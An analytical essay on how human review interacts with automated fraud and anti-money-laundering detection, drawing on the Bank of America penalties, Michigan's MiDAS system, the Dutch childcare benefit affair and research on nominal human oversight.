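The same formula gives the false alarms, with the corresponding error rates in place of *P* and *d*. In their example the software detects 98.4% of attacks and raises an alert on 14.3% of harmless events. The analyst recognises 90% of attacks and wrongly confirms 5% of false alarms. When the analyst reviews everything, *r* is 1 and

final detection = 0.984 × 0.90 ≈ 0.885

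final false alarms = 0.143 × 0.05 ≈ 0.007

In this example, 2% of events are attacks, so 10,000 events include 200 attacks and 9,800 harmless events. The software alone would stop about 197 attacks and wrongly block about 1,400 harmless events. With full review, the team stops 177 attacks and wrongly blocks about 70 harmless events. Full review therefore misses about 20 more attacks but avoids more than 1,300 wrongful blocks, or about 67 for each additional attack missed. Leaving aside the analysts' pay, full review is worth it unless a missed attack costs more than about 67 times as much as a wrongful block.

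A merchant's costs are far from that ratio. By the weights Amarasinghe and colleagues used, a missed fraud costs less than four times as much as a wrong refusal. Suppose 100 orders of equal value are in the review band and 15 are fraudulent. Refusing all of them would cost the equivalent of 68 orders, and approving all of them would cost 45. The analysts' decisions with the score would cost about 31, so people who miss half the frauds can still be worth employing if they refuse few honest customers.

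Aljumaily and colleagues chose their numbers for illustration and did not test the model on a real team. In their formulas, detection and false alarms both change linearly with the share of alerts reviewed. With fixed costs per error and per review, the cheapest choice is therefore to review either none or all of the alerts, so the formulas don't support their conclusion that the best share lies somewhere in between. Reviewing only some alerts could be cheapest if tired analysts made more mistakes or if the team reviewed the most doubtful alerts first, but the researchers leave both possibilities for later work.

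A more important assumption for fraud detection is that the software acts on every alert that nobody reviews. If unreviewed payments settle instead, as in PixSim, the second term in the brackets disappears and detection becomes *P* × *r* × *d*. Reviewing 12% of alerts then stops about 11% of attacks, compared with 97% under the original formula, and every additional review increases detection. Whether human review lowers or raises detection therefore depends on what happens to alerts that expire unreviewed.

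The effect of human review also depends on which decisions need confirmation. If two analysts in turn had to confirm each alert before the system acted, and their errors were independent, detection would fall to about 80%. At Amalgamated Bank, an analyst instead confirms each closure, and so can keep open a case that the agent would have closed. In the cyber-defence example, applying that rule to every event would require people to read about 8,400 more events to look for three missed attacks. With attacks that rare, people would probably recognise fewer than 90% of them.

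### Putting known frauds into the queue

Airport screeners rarely see real threats, so airports use threat image projection. As *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains, the system adds pre-recorded pictures of weapons to the X-ray images of real bags. Screeners then see targets more often and get feedback that the job otherwise lacks, and supervisors can use the results to measure performance. A fraud team could do the same by adding old, confirmed frauds to its queue.

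Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the principle on students who searched for one letter among others. They mixed 50 extra trials with a known target into a session and told participants afterwards where the target had been. In one experiment, this raised detection of the ordinary, rare targets from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant change in false alarms. Another experiment suggested that the benefit comes from making targets seem more common, not only from the feedback.

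The benefit was narrow, however. When participants searched for both a T and an O but the extra trials contained only one, they got no better at detecting the other. Eye tracking in a similar experiment, which seeded one letter more often, indicated why. Participants looked first at shapes resembling that letter and did not inspect more of the display overall. A fraud team that seeded its queue with stolen-card orders might therefore get no better at detecting customers whom a fraudster has persuaded to pay.

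Chen and Howe compared seeding with having two people read each mammogram. Their volunteers looked for simulated tumours, and the seeded cases raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. Hits and false alarms both increased. The volunteers became more willing to report a tumour but did not clearly get better at recognising one, and Chen and Howe decided against recommending a clinical trial.

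Professionals have done better in some tests. In two studies that Chen and Howe review, short bursts of frequent targets with feedback made airport screeners and cytologists (who examine cells for signs of disease) more willing to report a target and better at telling targets from harmless images. But the effect wears off within a few dozen cases. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that, of seven approaches in an earlier laboratory study, only bursts raised detection of rare targets, and false alarms also rose.

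If seeding mainly makes analysts more suspicious, they will refuse more often. At the merchant's costs, the extra refusals pay off only if more than about 21% of them stop fraud. A team whose queue contains 15% fraud also has less to gain from seeding than one whose queue contains 1%.

Seeded cases also take analysts' time. Becker and colleagues added 50 cases to 250 real ones, which is 20% more work. With that increase, six analysts have as much time for each alert as five would have without the seeded cases. In PixSim, losing one analyst in six made far more alerts expire under the fixed rule. A bank with short hold windows would have to seed during quiet hours or hire more staff to keep the test cases from pushing real frauds past their deadline.

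The case for seeding is stronger when it is used for measurement. A bank rarely knows how many frauds its analysts approve, but it knows the right answer for every case it inserts, including whether an analyst should have escalated it, and it can check whether the escalation reached anyone. But a team would need nearly 400 seeded frauds in each period it compares to have an 80% chance of noticing that the detection rate had fallen from 50% to 40%.

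## Alerts that software closes or never passes on

Seeded cases can only measure what analysts do with the alerts they receive. Between detection and investigation, software scores alerts, groups them, closes some and opens cases for others. At any of these steps, an alert can fail to reach an analyst without anyone having made a decision about that particular alert.

| Step | How an alert stops there | Last human decision that affected it |
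|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The customer's alerts don't add up to the total needed for a case | Someone set the total |
| Risk weight | The alert counts for little or nothing towards the total | Someone set the weights |
| Automatic triage | Software rates the alert as low risk and closes it | Someone approved the triage rules or model |
| Suppression rule | Software withholds or closes every alert of that kind | Someone wrote the rule, or cleared a similar alert earlier |
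| Case creation | No case opens, or a case opens and no analyst is free | Someone set the staffing budget |

The people in the last column made general decisions, sometimes years earlier, and the software applied them to customers they had never considered.

Bank of America is the best-documented example. On 13 October 2026, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, both penalized it. In FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), the bank admits willfully violating the law on money-laundering controls from at least January 2018 to July 2025. To establish willfulness, FinCEN had to show reckless disregard or willful blindness, but not that anyone knew the conduct was illegal. The OCC's $750 million penalty counts towards FinCEN's $1.2 billion, according to IBTimes UK, so the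 total is $1.2 billion.

The case concerns money-laundering and sanctions controls, and the software followed fixed rules. Crowley and Priamursky (2026) say in *What A $1.2 Billion Lesson Means For Your AI Strategy* that it is unclear whether the bank used AI.

### How 20 points became the price of a case

Bank of America monitored transactions with its own system, Event Processor. According to Legal 500, the system generally did not send single alerts to analysts. It gave each alert points, grouped the alerts by customer, and opened a case only when a group reached 20 points within 13 months. The 20-point threshold came from "stakeholder judgment", and the bank kept it until December 2023.

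Grouping alerts helps because one odd deposit means little, and an analyst who sees ten together can judge the pattern better than ten analysts who each see one. But nobody looks at the customer until enough points accumulate. US banks generally have 30 calendar days to file a suspicious activity report after they first detect the facts that may justify it, whereas Event Processor could collect points for up to 13 months before a person saw those facts.

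The weights determine how fast points add up, and the bank's own tests repeatedly showed that some high-risk factors earned only one point. Suppose a customer triggers a one-point alert every three weeks. If points expire after 13 months, the customer never has more than 19 at once and so never reaches the 20 needed to open a case. If each alert earned two points, a case would open at the tenth alert, after about six months. One person may have set the weight and another the threshold, without either deciding to ignore this customer.

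A weight can also be zero. Crowley and Priamursky report that the bank gave some customers with an "exempt" status no points for factors related to cash machines and to structuring (splitting transactions to avoid reporting requirements). The software could detect such a pattern any number of times without getting closer to opening a case. A zero weight therefore works like a suppression rule, but it might not appear on a list of the bank's suppression rules.

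The bank's tests also showed that between 38% and 45% of the groups scoring just under the 20-point threshold led to a suspicious activity report. A well-placed threshold would have few reportable cases just below it. Even a sample of ten groups would have exposed the problem, since at a 38% rate the chance that none of them leads to a report is 0.62¹⁰, or less than 1%.

So the bank had the evidence and did not act on it. In 2021 it recalibrated the system, which reduced the risk weights overall, and described this as "case load reduction" with "permissible" loss of reports. In 2023 its global head of financial crimes told a senior manager to repeat a test that had gone badly, and the conclusion of the second test was that Event Processor was "working as intended". That may have been literally true, but Woods and Sarter criticised aircraft designers for using the same defence.

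After lowering the threshold, the bank reviewed past activity once and identified nearly 8,900 reports it should have filed, covering nearly $4 billion. But lowering a threshold only helps with activity the software scores, and Event Processor had only limited coverage of deposits of money orders and similar instruments. Between October 2020 and May 2025, two online car-auction businesses received more than 680,000 money orders, which formed roughly 220,000 suspicious groups worth over $660 million, or about $3,000 per group. Many of the money orders were in round amounts that added up to just under $3,000, the level at which identification rules apply.

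Better software alone would not have been enough in that instance. Compliance staff recommended closing one of the two customers' accounts in 2022, citing more than 100 money-laundering cases. The team that managed the relationship called the customer "a large and valued client", and the bank adopted a mitigation plan instead.

### Thresholds that follow the number of staff

Bank of America seems to have kept its alert thresholds high partly because lowering them would create more work. ua.news' *Bank of America was fined $1.2 billion for systemic violations* reports that the bank expected lower thresholds to add about 16,000 investigations a month. The bank also expected the number of investigations to double, so it must already have been carrying out about 16,000 a month while the old thresholds held back about as many. Divided among the 750 extra employees the bank projected, the increase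 is about 21 investigations per person per month, or one each working day.

FinCEN found that managers had focused on resources instead of fixing the system, and that the bank had probably saved hundreds of millions of dollars. That estimate is plausible, since 750 extra employees would have cost $450 million over the six years from January 2018 to December 2023 if each had cost $100,000 a year.

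Manatt's *BSA AML Failures Prove Costly* describes an earlier case, covering 2009 to 2014, in which a Minneapolis-based bank capped the number of alerts based on its staffing. The bank agreed to pay $613 million. Under a cap, the chance that an analyst reviews a customer depends on how suspicious the other customers were that month.

Taking staffing into account can make sense, as PixSim's queue-aware rule showed for payments with a short deadline. Money-laundering alerts have no such deadline, so a bank with too few analysts can let the queue grow while it hires more. Managers and bank examiners can see a long queue and ask about it. If the bank raises the threshold instead, the queue stays short and they can't see the shortage from it.

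Legal 500 recommends that banks set an objective limit in advance on the number of cases they miss (false negatives). Bank of America had no such limit for most of the period. Without one, the "permissible" number of missed reports is however many the existing staff don't have time to find.

### Alerts without a case and alerts without an analyst

Two articles that the law firm Lowenstein Sandler published on the same day describe one of the OCC's main findings differently. Crowley and Priamursky, who cite a page of the OCC's order, write that 18% to 44% of the suspicious activity the system captured between 2019 and 2023 never reached investigation. Lowenstein Sandler's *AML Regulatory Roundup* (2026) reports that the bank filed no suspicious activity reports for 18% to 44% of potentially suspicious activity.

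Activity that nobody investigates usually produces no report, and neither does activity that an analyst investigates and finds innocent. A missing report therefore doesn't show that nobody investigated. If 30% of the activity went uninvestigated and analysts reported half of the rest, 65% of the activity would end without a report. Analysts would have investigated and cleared 35% of the activity, possibly without making any mistakes.

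Crowley and Priamursky's version is more likely to be right. It fits the OCC's announcement. *OCC Hits Bank of America With Record $750 Million Penalty* (2026), which restates that announcement, reports that the bank knew for years it was failing to escalate potentially suspicious activity to investigators. It would also be odd for a regulator to count every unreported item as a failure when some would turn out to be harmless. Neither article explains what varies between 18% and 44%, so the range can't show whether the problem was getting better or worse.

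The *Roundup* gives two causes that need different remedies. In some instances, the software created no case for activity that was suspicious enough to need one. In others, a case was open but the bank had too few people to work on it. Hiring analysts solves only the second problem.

Crowley and Priamursky also report that 200,000 alerts had no analyst assigned to them in 2024. The bank had dropped its 20-point threshold in December 2023, so part of this backlog may be activity that the old threshold would have hidden. If so, nobody was reviewing that activity before or after the change, but the change was still an improvement because a bank can count a backlog and work through it. The number of customers involved is harder to estimate, since one customer can have many alerts.

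In a December 2024 order, the OCC had already described a "systemic failure" at the bank to set appropriate thresholds for investigating alerts, Vixio's *Daily Dash* reports. The OCC also cited unsafe or unsound practices in staffing, internal audit and training. More than a year later, the bank was still failing to escalate alerts.

### Automatic triage

An alert below Event Processor's threshold could still count towards a later case, but triage software can close an alert for good. The file then shows an outcome such as "no further action", and a colleague who later reads the customer's history may assume an analyst made that decision, when no analyst has seen the alert. A label such as "closed by rule 14, not reviewed" would prevent that mistake and take almost no effort to add.

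Banks are especially tempted to close alerts automatically when their business grows quickly. In May 2026 the OCC (2026) announced an order against Community Federal Savings Bank in New York for deficiencies in its anti-money-laundering programme, including violations of the rules on reporting suspicious activity. According to Willkie's *OCC orders NY-based bank to improve AML compliance controls* (2026), the bank's payment processing, including cross-border payments, had increased significantly since 2020.

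Suppose a bank's analysts can review 1,000 alerts a month, and the number of monthly alerts rises from 2,000 to 20,000. To keep the queue from growing, the software must now close 95% of alerts instead of 50%, even if the new alerts are just as suspicious as the old ones. A very high closure rate is therefore a reason to examine the triage, but it doesn't prove the triage is wrong, because a badly tuned monitoring system can produce alerts that are nearly all false.

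### When an analyst's clearance becomes a rule

At Bank of America, a decision about one alert could become a rule that suppressed later ones. When a new alert matched criteria that an analyst had previously cleared as a false positive, the system released the payment automatically, according to Crowley and Priamursky.

They don't name the system, but it was probably not Event Processor, which scored customers' activity over many months. Software can release only a payment that has already been held, which points to sanctions screening, in which software compares the parties to a payment with lists of people and organisations that a bank may not do business with. On the same day as the other penalties, the Treasury's sanctions office settled with the bank for $11.6 million over 475 apparent violations. Legal 500 attributes these partly to poorly calibrated alerts and late updates to the lists.

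Reusing clearances saves a lot of pointless work. If a customer shares a name with someone on a sanctions list and pays rent every month, analysts would otherwise clear the same false match twelve times a year. But reuse also multiplies mistakes. Suppose analysts clear 1,000 alerts and are wrong about ten. If the software reuses each clearance 50 times, it releases 50,000 payments without review, 500 of them wrongly. The error rate is still 1%, so a manager who monitors only the rate will see no change.

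A correct clearance can also become wrong later if the list changes or the customer starts paying someone else. If the software compares only names, clearing one person also clears everyone who shares that name. In principle, a criminal who knew about the arrangement could send a harmless payment first and rely on the clearance afterwards.

Crowley and Priamursky observe that a single analyst's decision can in this way become a standing instruction with no written explanation. An analyst who clicks "false positive" probably thinks they are deciding about one payment. If the click also releases future payments, they have made policy, probably without knowing it and perhaps without the authority to do so.

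A bank can keep most of the savings by separating the decision to close an alert from the decision to create a rule. The first click would only close the alert. Creating a rule would take a second step, in which someone gives a reason, names an owner and sets an expiry date. The rule should apply to a specific payer, payee and list entry, and lapse when any of them changes. Crowley and Priamursky want legal, compliance, technology and operations staff to decide together which alerts may close automatically. This would help with deliberate rules, but staff can't discuss a rule that nobody knows exists. The bank therefore first needs a complete list of the conditions, including zero weights, under which its software closes or withholds an alert.

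### Sampling what the software closed

To find out what its software misses, a bank can take a random sample of closed alerts and have analysts investigate them as if they were new. Suppose that they examine 300 and find no missed case. If *p* is the share of all closures that are really missed cases, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

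(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

The upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the sample size. The true share may well be zero, but the sample can't rule out a share as high as about 1%, or 1,000 missed cases in 100,000 closures. The table gives the bound for other sample sizes. Its last column assumes 21 investigations per person per month, the rate implied by Bank of America's projection, although checking a closed alert may take less time than a full investigation.

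| Closed alerts sampled, none of them a missed case | 95% upper bound | Possible missed cases in 100,000 closures | Months of one analyst's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 4,900 | 3 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1,000 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 | 48 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 143 |

Most closed alerts are harmless, so it is more useful to compare missed cases with the cases the bank does find than to look at the error rate alone. If the software closed 100,000 alerts with an error rate of 1%, it would have missed 1,000 cases. If the bank's analysts filed 1,000 reports in the same period, the bank would have missed half of everything it should have reported.

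The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every missed case in the sample. In a study by Amarasinghe and colleagues, card-fraud analysts approved about half the frauds they reviewed. If reviewers of closed alerts also missed half, the bound for a clean sample of 300 would double to about 2%, or 2,000 cases. Reviewers should at least reach their own view before seeing the software's reason for closing an alert, since they might simply accept it.

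A single random sample of all closures can easily miss one bad rule. If a suppression rule accounts for 200 of the 100,000 closures, there is a 55% chance that a sample of 300 contains none of them. A bank should sample each rule separately, check all the closures of rules that affect few alerts, and take larger samples from new rules and from groups just under the threshold. Sampling 60 alerts per rule would be enough to reveal a badly wrong rule, but with 50 rules that means 3,000 reviews.

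Legal 500 warns against repeating a test just because the result is unwelcome. Repetition makes it more likely that a bank will get a sample with no missed cases even when some exist. If 1% of closures are missed cases, a sample of 300 has about a 5% chance of containing none. That chance rises to about 10% if the bank draws a second sample and keeps the better result, and to 40% with ten samples. A bank that repeats a test should combine the results, and it should decide beforehand how many missed cases will make it change a threshold or switch off a rule. Bank of America's tests found the problem, but nothing required anyone to act on the results.

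Sampling closed alerts can't find transactions that never raised an alert. It would have revealed nothing about the rules at Coinbase Europe that skipped certain addresses, or about money orders that Event Processor didn't cover. A bank could also sample ordinary transactions, but suspicious ones may be so rare that it would need a huge sample. If one in 10,000 is reportable, the bank would have to review about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Submitting invented transactions and checking which products and payment types the rules cover takes far less work.

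### Why a falling escalation rate is ambiguous

Banks that introduce new triage software often want analysts to receive fewer alerts, so a fall in the escalation rate can look like success. The invented figures below show three ways the rate could drop from 10% to 6%. Each row starts with 10,000 alerts.

| Situation | Escalated | Reportable cases escalated | Reportable cases closed | Share of escalations that are reportable |
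|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 1,000 | 400 | 100 | 40% |
| Better software | 600 | 420 | 80 | 70% |
| Higher threshold | 600 | 300 | 200 | 50% |
| Less crime | 600 | 240 | 60 | 40% |

The escalation rate is the same in the last three rows, even though a higher threshold doubles the number of missed cases and better software reduces it. The share of escalations that lead to a report doesn't reveal the missed cases either. It rises from 40% to 50% with the higher threshold because the bank now investigates only the most obvious cases, and a manager could present this as a gain in efficiency. The number of reportable cases closed would show the difference, but the bank doesn't know that number unless it samples closed alerts.

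The sample also has to be large enough for the comparison. On average, 300 closed alerts would include two or three missed cases with the better software and about six with the higher threshold, and chance could easily hide that difference. With 3,000 closed alerts, the expected numbers are about 26 and 64. A sample big enough to catch a disastrous rule may therefore be too small to show which of two reasonable systems is better.

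Suppression rules can raise the escalation rate even as more cases are missed. If a rule withholds 5,000 of the 10,000 alerts before anyone counts them, 600 escalations make up 12% of the counted alerts instead of 6% of the total. Anyone comparing rates before and after a change needs to know whether both counts include withheld alerts.

A bank can also check its software against subpoenas and inquiries from law enforcement, by counting how many of the customers named in them the software had already sent to an analyst. For several years, such requests and other external events prompted more than a third of Bank of America's investigations. The police don't choose their targets at random, so the share of these customers already flagged isn't an estimate of how many cases the software catches overall. But if that share falls after a change to the software, and the requests still concern similar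 crimes, the bank has reason to suspect that it is missing more, even if its escalation figures look better.

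## Human review that does not decide anything

Sending every alert to a person would ensure that someone sees it, but not that someone makes a decision about it. A reviewer may not know why the software flagged the case, may have one minute for work that takes twenty, or may lack the authority to overturn the result. Such a review is nominal, meaning that the outcome is the same as it would have been without the reviewer.

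### Three versions of one fraud review

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, classify human involvement by how much a person's answers can change the result. They treat the whole system as an oracle machine, which in the theory of computation is a program that pauses at certain points, sends a question to an outside source and continues with the answer. Here the outside source is the reviewer.

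A question counts as a "real query" only if different answers are possible and they lead to different sets of possible results. Asking for an opinion and then ignoring it is therefore not a real query. Offering a stop button is not one either, because halting the program produces no result.

Suppose a bank's software holds a $4,000 transfer to a new recipient. The table shows how the same review would look under each of the main types that Chiodo and colleagues describe.

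| Type | What the analyst can do | Real queries |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | Let the software's refusal take effect, or suspend the case without a decision | None |
| Endpoint action | Read the score and the records, then approve or refuse | One, at the end |
| Involved interaction | Answer questions during the investigation, such as whether the customer has met the recipient, with each answer changing what the software examines next | More than one, with no limit set in advance |

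Under trivial monitoring, an analyst who thinks a refusal is wrong can't release the payment. The analyst can only confirm the refusal or suspend the case, and the hold window keeps running while the case is suspended. If the bank's default is to refuse the payment when the window expires, both options lead to a refusal. If the default is to pay, a suspended payment goes through when the window expires, and the analyst may not know this.

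An endpoint action can turn into trivial monitoring without any change to the software. If the analyst refuses every payment that scores above 0.8 and approves the rest, the score alone determines each decision. A low rate of overturned recommendations doesn't prove this has happened, since the software may be right. If the software is wrong in 2% of cases, a reviewer who catches every error still has a 13% chance of overturning nothing in 100 cases. Over 300 cases that chance is about 0.2%, so a reviewer who has overturned nothing by then is probably missing errors, provided the 2% figure is correct.

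Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction because each question reveals something about what the software is doing, and the reviewer gets several chances to correct it. But they don't judge involvement by the number of questions alone. Answering twenty yes-or-no questions fixed in advance is equivalent to making one choice from a list of 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations, so a bank that makes its analysts fill in a longer form has not necessarily involved them more.

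Their argument for involved interaction is theoretical. They drew their list of ways human review fails from the literature and from consultations with more than 25 start-ups, and they did not compare the results of the three designs. In the trial by Singh and colleagues, a security-alert assistant that exchanged suggestions with the user over several rounds gave mixed results. The classification is more useful for checking whether a reviewer can affect the result at all than for ranking the designs in which the reviewer can.

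### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency launched MiDAS, software to process benefit claims and detect fraud, in October 2013. MiDAS followed fixed rules arranged in logic trees. The agency wanted it to decide as many parts of the process as possible, according to Justia's summary of a federal appeals ruling, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

An earlier ruling in the litigation, Justia's *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), describes how the software flagged a claim, sent a questionnaire, decided whether there had been fraud, issued a notice and began collecting the money. Collection could mean intercepting tax refunds or garnishing wages. A person could perform some of the steps in this process but did not have to.

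If the claimant didn't return the questionnaire, the software made a finding of fraud, as the appeals ruling on FindLaw explains. Certain multiple-choice answers had the same effect. Fraud was therefore the default finding when the time to respond ran out, and the software did not distinguish a claimant who never saw the questionnaire from one who had no innocent explanation.

Published figures for how often MiDAS was wrong vary widely because they cover different cases. They come from Metro Times, Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) and two 2017 announcements by the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* and *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*.

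| Cases reviewed | Fraud findings not upheld | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Most of about 8,500 cases from the administrative court | 92% | Metro Times |
| Some of the 53,633 cases flagged from late 2013 to mid-2015 | 93% | Michigan Public |
| Cases reviewed in early 2017, out of about 28,000 | 47.5% | Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, May 2017 |
| All 40,195 unappealed cases decided by software alone | 85% | Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, August 2017 |
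| All 22,589 unappealed cases that software began and then referred to an investigator | 44% | Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, August 2017 |

The last two rows are the most complete, and together they imply that the agency reversed about 44,000 of 62,784 findings, or 70%. The best-known figure, 93%, covers only part of that total. Gilman writes in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology that MiDAS accused over 40,000 people without human involvement, but the state counted 40,195 cases decided by software alone, and one person could have several cases. The review covered 49,910 people across all types of case.

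In most of the reversed cases, the agency found that people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. In others, the software had relied on wages that employers reported by the quarter, and the agency later found that the person had not earned those wages in the weeks they claimed benefits for. A reviewer could have asked about both intent and timing.

In the 40,195 cases, no member of staff decided anything before the penalty. An investigator took part in the other 22,589, and the lower reversal rate suggests that this helped. But the two groups may have differed from the start, and both include only cases that ended in a penalty, so false accusations that investigators stopped aren't counted. The 44% reversal rate therefore isn't the investigators' overall error rate, but it does show that they failed to stop nearly 10,000 wrong findings. The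 announcement doesn't describe what information the investigators could see or how much time they had.

The claimants had the best reason to raise doubts, but often could not. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order* describes a system that by most accounts gave little or no notice and in many instances failed to allow appeals. The court was ruling on motions to dismiss, before any trial. Those who did appeal joined a backlog that reached 23,000 cases, according to Metro Times.

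The agency switched off automatic decisions in August 2015, after about 22 months. That autumn, it said employees would start double-checking the software's findings. In April 2016, the state's auditor found that the agency still needed to explain its accusations better, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). The agency did not finish its review until August 2017, when it was refunding more than $20.8 million.

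### The Dutch childcare benefit affair

In the Netherlands, staff reviewed childcare benefit cases that software had selected. The tax authority pays this benefit to about 583,000 households in advance and corrects the amount later. From 2013 it used a risk model that learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection regulator (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), explains how this worked.

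Each month the model gave every application a score from 0 to 1, based on several dozen indicators, including the distance between home and nursery and whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The 100 applications with the highest scores went to staff, and most of the rest became formal decisions automatically. The tax authority also said that staff in principle checked every application scoring above 0.8.

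Dutch staff could check an applicant's details, phone them, ask for documents and approve the application, so their review was formally an endpoint action. But they could not see which indicators had produced the score. Hiding the software's reasons can be good practice when a reviewer is supposed to reach an independent view. These staff, however, knew that the software had selected the application and never learned why, so they could not test the suspicion this raised.

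A reviewer in that position can only search the file for something wrong. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the authority could take back all of a family's benefit over a missing signature, and that staff could label an applicant a fraudster however minor the error. Anyone with that label who had to repay more than €3,000 was then marked by default, without any check, as having acted with intent or gross negligence, and so could not repay in instalments.

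The two reports differ on what happened to payments during the review. Amnesty International writes that selection immediately suspended payments. The regulator's report, which Amnesty cites for this, says that a review could delay payment and that the authority paid any arrears after approving the application.

The model also accounts for less of the affair than many summaries suggest. If staff received 100 applications a month, the total from 2013 to 2019 would be about 7,000 or 8,000, although the 0.8 rule may have added more. By June 2021, 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims. Amnesty doesn't claim that the model caused all the harm, and it also describes staff choosing targets themselves. After an alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, staff widened the investigation to all 6,047 applicants of that nationality, which made it more discriminatory.

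Parents raised doubts early, but when they asked what was wrong with their applications, the authority often didn't answer. In 2014 it stopped the benefits of 230 families over "indications of fraud", and officials admitted in 2018 that only 27 cases involved fraud, according to DutchNews.nl (2019).

In April 2017 someone told the regulator that the authority was recording dual nationality and might be using nationality to select people for checks. The authority denied both in a letter that July. Its director of benefits corrected the denial in April 2019. The information needed to confirm the tip had been in the authority's systems throughout, but the regulator saw it only when it inspected them.

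The regulator found that the model's use of nationality was unnecessary and discriminatory. The Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021) records that the government accepted the regulator's conclusions. The regulator later fined the finance minister, as head of the tax authority, €2.75 million, according to Computable.

### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" in a paper she presented in 2016 and published in a journal in 2019. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can similarly protect the technology and the company behind it by absorbing the blame, even if the operator had little control.

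Chiodo and colleagues apply this idea to the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The software first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but did not warn the operator until 0.2 seconds before, which is about as long as a person takes to react. The operator was held criminally liable, and Uber was not. But the operator had been looking down for the last six seconds, allegedly at a phone. Someone watching the road might have braked without a warning, so the operator had more control than the 0.2 seconds suggests.

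Neither public-benefit case fits Elish's pattern well, because the blame did not fall on front-line staff. In both countries, the accused were the first people harmed. In the Netherlands, the blame moved up to the cabinet, which resigned in January 2021. In Michigan, claimants sued the software contractors and agency officials. According to a news story on the AI Incident Database, the judge rejected the contractors' defence that they had only followed the state's orders. In 2023 a split appeals court criticised the system but held that the agency's leaders need not face a jury (Ferguson, 2023, *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error*).

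Adding a second reviewer may add little, because each may do less when the other is there, which psychologists call social loafing. Suppose a reviewer working alone catches half the frauds. Two who work equally carefully and independently would catch 75%. If sharing the job made each of them catch only 30%, together they would catch 51%, and the bank would be paying two reviewers to catch barely more fraud than one.

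In a simulated flight task in 2000, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that pairs were as likely as people working alone to follow wrong automated advice. Two people who trust the same faulty display can make the same mistake, so this result doesn't prove that either partner took less care. The reviewers of a fraud case usually share a display too, so the 75% is optimistic even if neither takes less care.

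The designers of screening software and the staff who check its alarms can also rely on each other too much. Chiodo and colleagues describe how, at the Melbourne Cricket Ground in 2025, a scanner flagged two men who were carrying firearms. Staff were supposed to search anyone flagged, but did not pass a metal detector over either man. Chiodo and colleagues suggest that fatigue and a long run of false alarms may explain this. Designers may tolerate false alarms because they expect staff to check them, and the number of false alarms may then lead staff to stop checking.

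The reply to Elish is that nobody will act unless a named person is responsible. That person has a reason to look closely, and colleagues know whom to tell about their doubts. In the Coinbase Europe case, one company knew about the faulty rules and another was legally responsible for them, so a named owner might have shortened the delay. British financial regulation requires firms to name the senior managers responsible for particular areas, for similar reasons.

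The Michigan figures show the limits of having a named official sign each decision. The software alone produced 40,195 unappealed findings in about 22 months, or nearly 90 per working day. One official signing all of them would have had about five and a half minutes for each, even doing nothing else. Dutch staff handled far fewer of the model's selections, but putting their names on the files would not have helped them understand the score or allowed them to change the €3,000 rule.

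Naming the person who controls the rule makes more sense. Someone at the Michigan agency had the authority to turn off automatic decisions, and doing so stopped new ones at once. This isn't enough, though, since managers at Bank of America had the authority and the test results and still kept the threshold. The named person also needs to answer to someone who isn't on the team whose workload or budget would suffer from a change.

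More human involvement can make blame harder to assign. If an analyst and a program exchange 15 questions and answers before refusing a payment, even a complete log may not show which exchange caused the mistake. Chiodo and colleagues suggest that courts borrow from British asbestos cases in which nobody could tell which employer had exposed a worker to the fatal fibre. Judges held each employer liable for materially increasing the risk, sometimes in proportion to the time worked there. A court could divide liability for a false accusation between the agency that set the rules, the contractor that built them and the managers who decided how long a review could take. But there is no obvious way to measure how much a badly designed screen added to the risk, whereas time worked is easy to measure.

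### What the law requires of human review

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the person explicitly consents, the decision is necessary for a contract, or a law authorises it. The regulation's preamble mentions preventing fraud and tax evasion as a possible purpose of such a law. With consent or a contract, the person must still be able to obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include its own suitable safeguards.

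The EU's Court of Justice considered nominal human review in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculated scores for banks, which then decided whether to lend. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The court was answering questions from a German court, which still had to decide the dispute, so Chiodo and colleagues overstate the ruling when they write that it found SCHUFA in breach of the GDPR.

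The ruling could matter for fraud detection because banks also buy scores from other companies. If a bank closed accounts whenever an outside score passed a threshold, the supplier might be the one making the automated decision. A single refused card payment probably doesn't affect a person significantly enough for Article 22 to apply, but a closed account might.

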